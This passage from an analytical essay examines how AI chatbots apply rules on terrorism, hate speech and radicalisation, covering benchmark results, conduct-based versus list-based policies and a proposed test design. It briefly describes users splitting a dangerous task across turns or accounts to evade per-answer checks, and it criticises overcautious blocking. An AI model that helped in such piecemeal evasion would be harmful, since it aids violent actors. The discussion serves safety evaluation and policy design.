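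Most of the gains came from models that had been flagging far too much. One small model labelled almost every comment in a dataset hateful when it answered directly. With separate questions it corrected 1,255 of those false positives, nearly always by classifying the comment as abusive but not targeted at a group. The same mechanism caused the losses, because one wrong "no" is enough to clear a text. A model called Decider found 76 per cent of the hateful HateCheck texts when it answered directly, but only 17 per cent with separate questions.

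The same arithmetic applies to the rewritten terrorism rule, which needs at least three yes answers, for the act, the target and the contribution. If a model answers each question correctly 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will catch only 73 per cent of the requests that meet all three conditions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). But errors are rarely independent, and the commercial models found more of the hateful texts, not fewer, while wrongly labelling more of the others as hateful. A developer therefore cannot predict without testing whether such a rule will catch more or fewer requests.

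Another result suggests that models may have trouble applying conduct-based rules. The decision models had F1 scores above 0.92 for identifying which group a HateCheck text referred to, but none scored above 0.54 for identifying the kind of hateful conduct it contained, such as a threat or dehumanisation. If this held for political violence, models would be better at recognising whom a request names than what it describes. But identifying conduct was the harder task, because the groups were about equally common, while three of the six kinds of conduct together made up less than 5 per cent of the texts. The researchers did not report these scores for the commercial models.

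Paschalides and colleagues also tested whether supplying a definition helped. It significantly improved agreement with annotators in eight of 28 comparisons and reduced it in eight. Overall scores don't show much of the effect on individual verdicts. For one model on one dataset, the definition changed 21 per cent of verdicts, with 7 per cent of the texts going from wrong to right and 14 per cent from right to wrong. As in the earlier studies of definitions, these scores measure agreement with annotators, not whether the model followed the written rule.

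Splitting a rule into separate questions does have advantages that accuracy scores don't measure. A moderator can see that a model cleared a text because it found abuse but no targeted group, and can check that answer. Splitting also makes disagreements about the definition easier to locate. The definition in one of the datasets excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual, and someone who rejects that choice can point to the question that contains it.

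### Scoring how a chatbot handles a conversation

Rules about single requests fit poorly when a user expresses a grievance but doesn't ask for help with a task. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the international response to the 2019 mosque attacks, has built a benchmark called Elevate for such conversations. Windeler and Rice explain in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that a simulated user talks to a chatbot over several turns, and judges then score the chatbot's responses. The scenarios draw on published intelligence research, and the panel that reviews them includes people who help others leave violent extremism.

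In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026), Mackenzie Rice, an adviser to the foundation, says it tested 11 chatbots on two kinds of scenario. In "exploration" scenarios, the user looks for information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to refuse or give an incomplete answer. In "expression" scenarios, the user vents a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid escalating it ideologically.

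The benchmark scores the chatbot's conduct, so a judge does not have to decide whether the user is an extremist. A man furious about a mosque or a military occupation can have a long, sympathetic conversation, and the chatbot fails only if it makes matters worse. This is better than a refusal for people who are nowhere near committing violence.

Scoring still depends on contested terms, because judges have to decide what counts as ideological escalation. Rice acknowledges that both the people consulted and the evaluators disagreed about where to set the threshold. The foundation therefore fails a chatbot when a majority of judges fail it. This treats a narrow split like a unanimous vote, so publishing the votes for each scenario would show developers which failures the judges disagreed on. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) likewise organises its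 tests by ideology and phase of radicalisation, and informed people can dispute both.

Tech Against Terrorism tested more than 130 systems with prompts designed to imitate people organising terrorism, according to Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*. Like both benchmarks, this test measured how finished systems behave and did not compare one rule with another. To learn whether the rule made a difference, someone would have to test the same model with each version of it.

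### When everything depends on who benefits

The recruitment post is the strongest example for critics of conduct-based rules. If the user deletes the sentence about the next raid, all that remains is "Defend your homeland. Join us." A militia that kills villagers, a national army or a volunteer rescue service could use those words. Nothing in the text distinguishes them, so the model needs information about the group.

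The same problem arises in research on hate speech. One of the definitions in HATEDECIDE counts "support for hateful entities" as hateful even if the text attacks nobody, so Paschalides and colleagues had to give that definition a separate branch that skips the question about targets. A rule against supporting certain people or groups needs a way to decide which ones it covers.

A developer could base the rule on conduct, forbidding help with recruiting or fundraising for any organisation that regularly and deliberately attacks civilians, whether or not a state backs it. The listed group and the militia would both lose this help, while the group that attacks only soldiers could keep it unless the company's violence rule applied.

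A rule based on conduct is fairer than a government list but harder to apply. The model's knowledge of a group may be years old, and for an obscure militia it may consist of accusations by the group's enemies. The phrase "regular practice" will also cause arguments, because most armies that fight long wars kill civilians unlawfully at some point. The developer would probably end up with its own list of groups, but it could publish the criteria and the evidence, so that critics could argue about whether an attack happened and who ordered it.

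A rule on fundraising has good reason to consider the whole organisation, because money raised for a group's clinic may pay for rifles. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument when it upheld the law on material support. The argument is much weaker for a tribute to the group's schools, since a chatbot that writes one saves the group perhaps ten minutes of an editor's time. The remaining worry is that praise makes the group respectable. People who think any such praise is harmful will find a conduct-based rule too permissive, and no redrafting can satisfy both them and people who think the tribute is ordinary political speech.

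### Identical requests and disputed facts

Harmless and harmful users can also make the same request. A translator and a recruiter may both want an accurate English version of the same speech. Category-based rules cannot separate the two either, so they can avoid helping the recruiter only by refusing both. A rule based on contribution at least lets the model decide according to how much its answer would help the few recruiters who ask.

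A user can also divide a dangerous task into pieces that each look ordinary. Judging one answer at a time can miss this, because no single answer contributes much, so the rule has to apply to the whole conversation. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can do this, using dialogues that begin harmlessly and become unsafe as the user's intent emerges. A determined user could still spread the pieces over several accounts or chatbots, which only monitoring outside the conversation might detect.

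The elements of a conduct rule also contain disputed words. Humanitarian law protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities, and governments disagree about what counts as direct participation and how long it lasts. A villager who carries ammunition for a militia one day may be farming the next. Engineers at a power station are civilians, but the two sides may disagree about whether the station is a lawful target, as Russia and Ukraine did at the UN.

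"Incitement" is no clearer. American constitutional law generally protects a call for violence unless the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. British law prohibits much more, including recklessly encouraging support for a banned group. A developer that replaced "terrorism" with "incitement to violence against civilians" would still be relying on contested terms.

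Replacing a contested label with a description of conduct is still worthwhile because the remaining disputes are smaller. People who disagree about whether rebels are terrorists can usually agree that children at a market are civilians. Policy writers can reduce the disputes further by stating how the rule treats off-duty soldiers, police and armed villagers. They can also replace "incitement" with "urging people to attack a person, a place or a group of people".

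### Lists only where the law requires them

Most companies cannot ignore government lists, so a practical policy has to combine them with rules about conduct. One such policy would apply the conduct-based rule to everything the model writes. It would use lists only to decide who may hold an account, as sanctions law requires, and to decline or warn about a text when the law that applies to the user makes it illegal to produce or publish.

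Under this hybrid, the model would refuse both supporters' recruitment posts because of the raid. It would help with the tribute to the militia's schools anywhere, unless some other law forbade it. Because American and British law differ on praise for listed groups, the model should help an American who writes the other tribute independently of the group, but might decline the same request in Britain if the group is banned there. If it declines, it should name the list and the date it checked, so the user knows the refusal comes from British law and can find out whether the group is still listed.

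This limits the unequal treatment of the two supporters to places where legislators have imposed it. The historian and the novelist would normally be unaffected.

The hybrid has a serious weakness in countries whose governments use such lists against opponents. The military government in the earlier example could list the rebels, and then every newspaper that interviews them. A promise to follow the law wherever it applies would make the chatbot a tool of that government. China's ban on Falun Gong raises the same problem. However the rule is worded, the company still has to make a political decision about which legal demands to obey and where to withdraw its service instead.

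A cautious company that is unsure what the law requires could also widen the exception by blocking every mention of a listed group. Counting list-based refusals separately would make this visible. With that safeguard, the hybrid is better than applying one government's list to all users, although it is better suited to companies that operate mainly under independent courts.

### Testing a conduct-based rule

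A conduct-based rule is meant to decide outcomes by the acts described, regardless of the label. A developer can test this by making small changes to a request, varying the acts and the label separately.

| Change to the request | Example | Expected effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail | The meeting is on Wednesday instead of Tuesday | None |
| Label | "Terrorists" instead of "militants" | None |
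| Side | A government militia instead of a rebel group, with the same acts | None, unless a legal list applies |
| Target | The post invites people to attack families at a market instead of soldiers | Decline under this rule instead of the general violence rule |
| Contribution | Write a new call to join a raid on a village instead of analysing an old one | Help becomes decline |
| Intent | The user hopes that readers will attack a village, in a request near the threshold | Help becomes decline |

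The irrelevant changes are neutral controls, like those in the study of conflict reports, and the developer has to subtract their effect before attributing any difference to the label. The label swaps should follow the design suggested earlier for "terrorist" and "militant". The requests should state whom the group attacks and include peaceful tasks such as the tribute.

The last three rows are matched pairs in which one element changes, and the verdict or the reason for it should change too. Recording the reason matters most in the pair that changes the target, because the model would decline both versions and the refusals alone might not show whether it noticed the change. Existing benchmarks contain parts of this design. Mavi and colleagues wrote lawful counterparts to prompts that violate the law of war, but the two often ask for quite different things, so a model could tell them apart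 by tone. *HRGuard* (2026), which studies manipulation in relationships, comes closer to a label swap. It divides 1,000 dialogues into two halves that differ in wording but have the same content and expected outcome.

Before the test, several people with different politics who did not write the rule should decide what it implies for each request, working alone and using only the written text. If they disagree, the rule is ambiguous, and the developer should revise it or report the case separately. The developer can then test the same model with the old rule and the new one, starting a fresh conversation each time and repeating every request to measure chance variation.

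Suppose a model changes its verdict on 5 per cent of 400 requests after an irrelevant edit and on 10 per cent after a label swap. The label then accounts for about five percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly one to nine if the two sets of changes are independent. With 100 requests, the interval would include zero. The direction of the changes shows whether the word makes the model stricter. It does if 34 of the 40 changes after the label swap go from helping to declining when the request says "terrorists". If 20 go each way, the model is unstable but not biased against the word.

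The developer should publish the results separately for each kind of change, since *OpenSafeIntent* found that averages hide inconsistent behaviour. A new rule that halved the effect of labels but missed more recruitment for raids would not be an improvement. The test also has to cover the languages people use. In Arabic, for example, one swap should replace "shaheed" with an ordinary word for someone who has died.
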